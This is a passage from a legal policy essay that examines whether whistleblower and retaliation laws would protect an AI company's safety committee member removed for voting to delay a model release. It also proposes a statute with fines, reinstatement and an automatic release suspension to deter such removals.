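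Her claim under section 806 would fail because she is not an employee, a shareholder removed her, and she reported no fraud. If the company had told investors that the tests found no danger and she had reported that statement as false, her report would have covered a protected subject, but she would still have faced the other two obstacles.

California's general whistleblower law would not help her either. Section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code protects employees who report information that they reasonably believe discloses a violation of law. In *Nazif v. Computer Sciences Corporation*, before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, an accountant's retaliation claims failed because he could not show that he had reported a material breach of securities law or refused to take part in an illegal act. His public-policy claim failed along with them.

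The words "harmful activity" in *Lidow* might cover her concern about the virus. But she was not an employee, and the court left shareholders' voting rights to Delaware law. The court also assumed, without deciding, that Lidow's complaints involved a public policy important enough to support his claim.

SB 53 comes closest because she wouldn't need to allege a violation. If the company's head of safety research had cast the same vote and the board had dismissed her for it, she could argue that her objection disclosed a catastrophic danger. It wouldn't matter much that everyone on the committee already knew the test results. The California Supreme Court held in 2023 that section 1102.5 can protect an employee for telling an employer something it already knows.

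She might still lose, because asking for six more weeks is not the same as reporting that the model is dangerous, and she may not know whether it is. A safety committee will often face that kind of doubt, but a law that protects only people who report a specific danger gives members a reason to exaggerate the danger. The other reports that SB 53 protects create a similar temptation. Large developers must follow their own published safety plans, so a member who fears dismissal could search the plan for a missed step and turn her scientific disagreement into an accusation.

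### Protecting the vote itself

A statute could avoid these problems by protecting the committee's ordinary work. It might read, "No person may remove or penalise a safety committee member because of a good-faith vote, request for testing or opinion about a model's safety." The words "no person" would cover the founder when she votes her shares, and "member" would include outside directors and consultants. A member would not have to show that anyone broke the law or that the model was dangerous. The good-faith requirement would not protect a member who voted against a release because she had invested in a competitor.

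The statute should define a contributing factor as one that helped bring about the removal, alone or with other reasons. That would prevent a repeat of the argument over Murray's jury instructions. The statute could also presume retaliation if a removal came within 90 days of a vote to delay, and require the founder to prove that she would have removed the member anyway. The EU directive already shifts the burden of proof in a similar way.

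Congress could add a rule like the one in Murray's case, requiring members to certify that their decisions are independent and forbidding anyone to pressure them. A member who complained about pressure would then be reporting a violation of law. But Murray would have had no claim if he had kept writing gloomy reports and said nothing about the traders, so a member who votes no without complaining would still need the direct protection.

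A rule against retaliation would limit the founder less than for-cause protection would, since she could still dismiss a member for incompetence or because they couldn't work together. It would also be easier to evade, because she could wait 91 days and give no reason, and the member would then have to prove her motive.

Delaware or Congress could apply the clause to a shareholder's vote. If California did, the founder would cite the part of *Lidow* that treats shareholder voting as an internal affair.

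### What would deter the founder

Suppose releasing the model six weeks early would earn the company an extra $100 million. The virologist is paid $300,000 a year and has two years left to serve, so she would lose $600,000 in pay. Even with legal fees as high as Murray's, the company would owe her about $2.4 million, less than 3% of what it gained. Doubling her back pay would raise the total to only about $3 million.

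A fine on the company could be much larger. If only one in four wrongly removed members could prove retaliation, the fine would have to exceed $400 million to make the early release unprofitable on average. SB 53's fines, which are for breaking its publication and reporting rules, are at most $1 million per violation. A legislature could instead set the fine as a share of revenue, such as 2%, which would be $400 million at a company with revenue of $20 billion. Shareholders who opposed the removal would bear part of the cost, though they would also have shared the profit.

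Reinstatement would do more to protect the committee's later decisions, because the founder would lose her compliant replacement. But Murray's case shows how slow the courts can be, and a judge may refuse to order temporary reinstatement, as happened with the inspectors general. Section 806 lets an employee go to federal court if the Labor Department has not made a final decision within 180 days, but the six-week dispute would be over long before then.

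Suspending the release would remove the founder's reason for hurrying. The suspension would have to start automatically when the member was removed, before anyone could download the model. It could last until a judge decided whether the member was likely to prove retaliation. If that took 30 days and the founder was in the right, her company would lose about $71 million of the $100 million. A ten-day limit would reduce the loss to about $24 million, but would give the judge little time to understand the evidence.

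The law should also stop the company from paying a member to end the suspension. A member who could win $2.4 million might accept $5 million to leave quietly, and the founder would still profit greatly. She should be free to settle her claim for damages, which compensate her, but only a court or regulator should be able to end the suspension early, because it protects the public.
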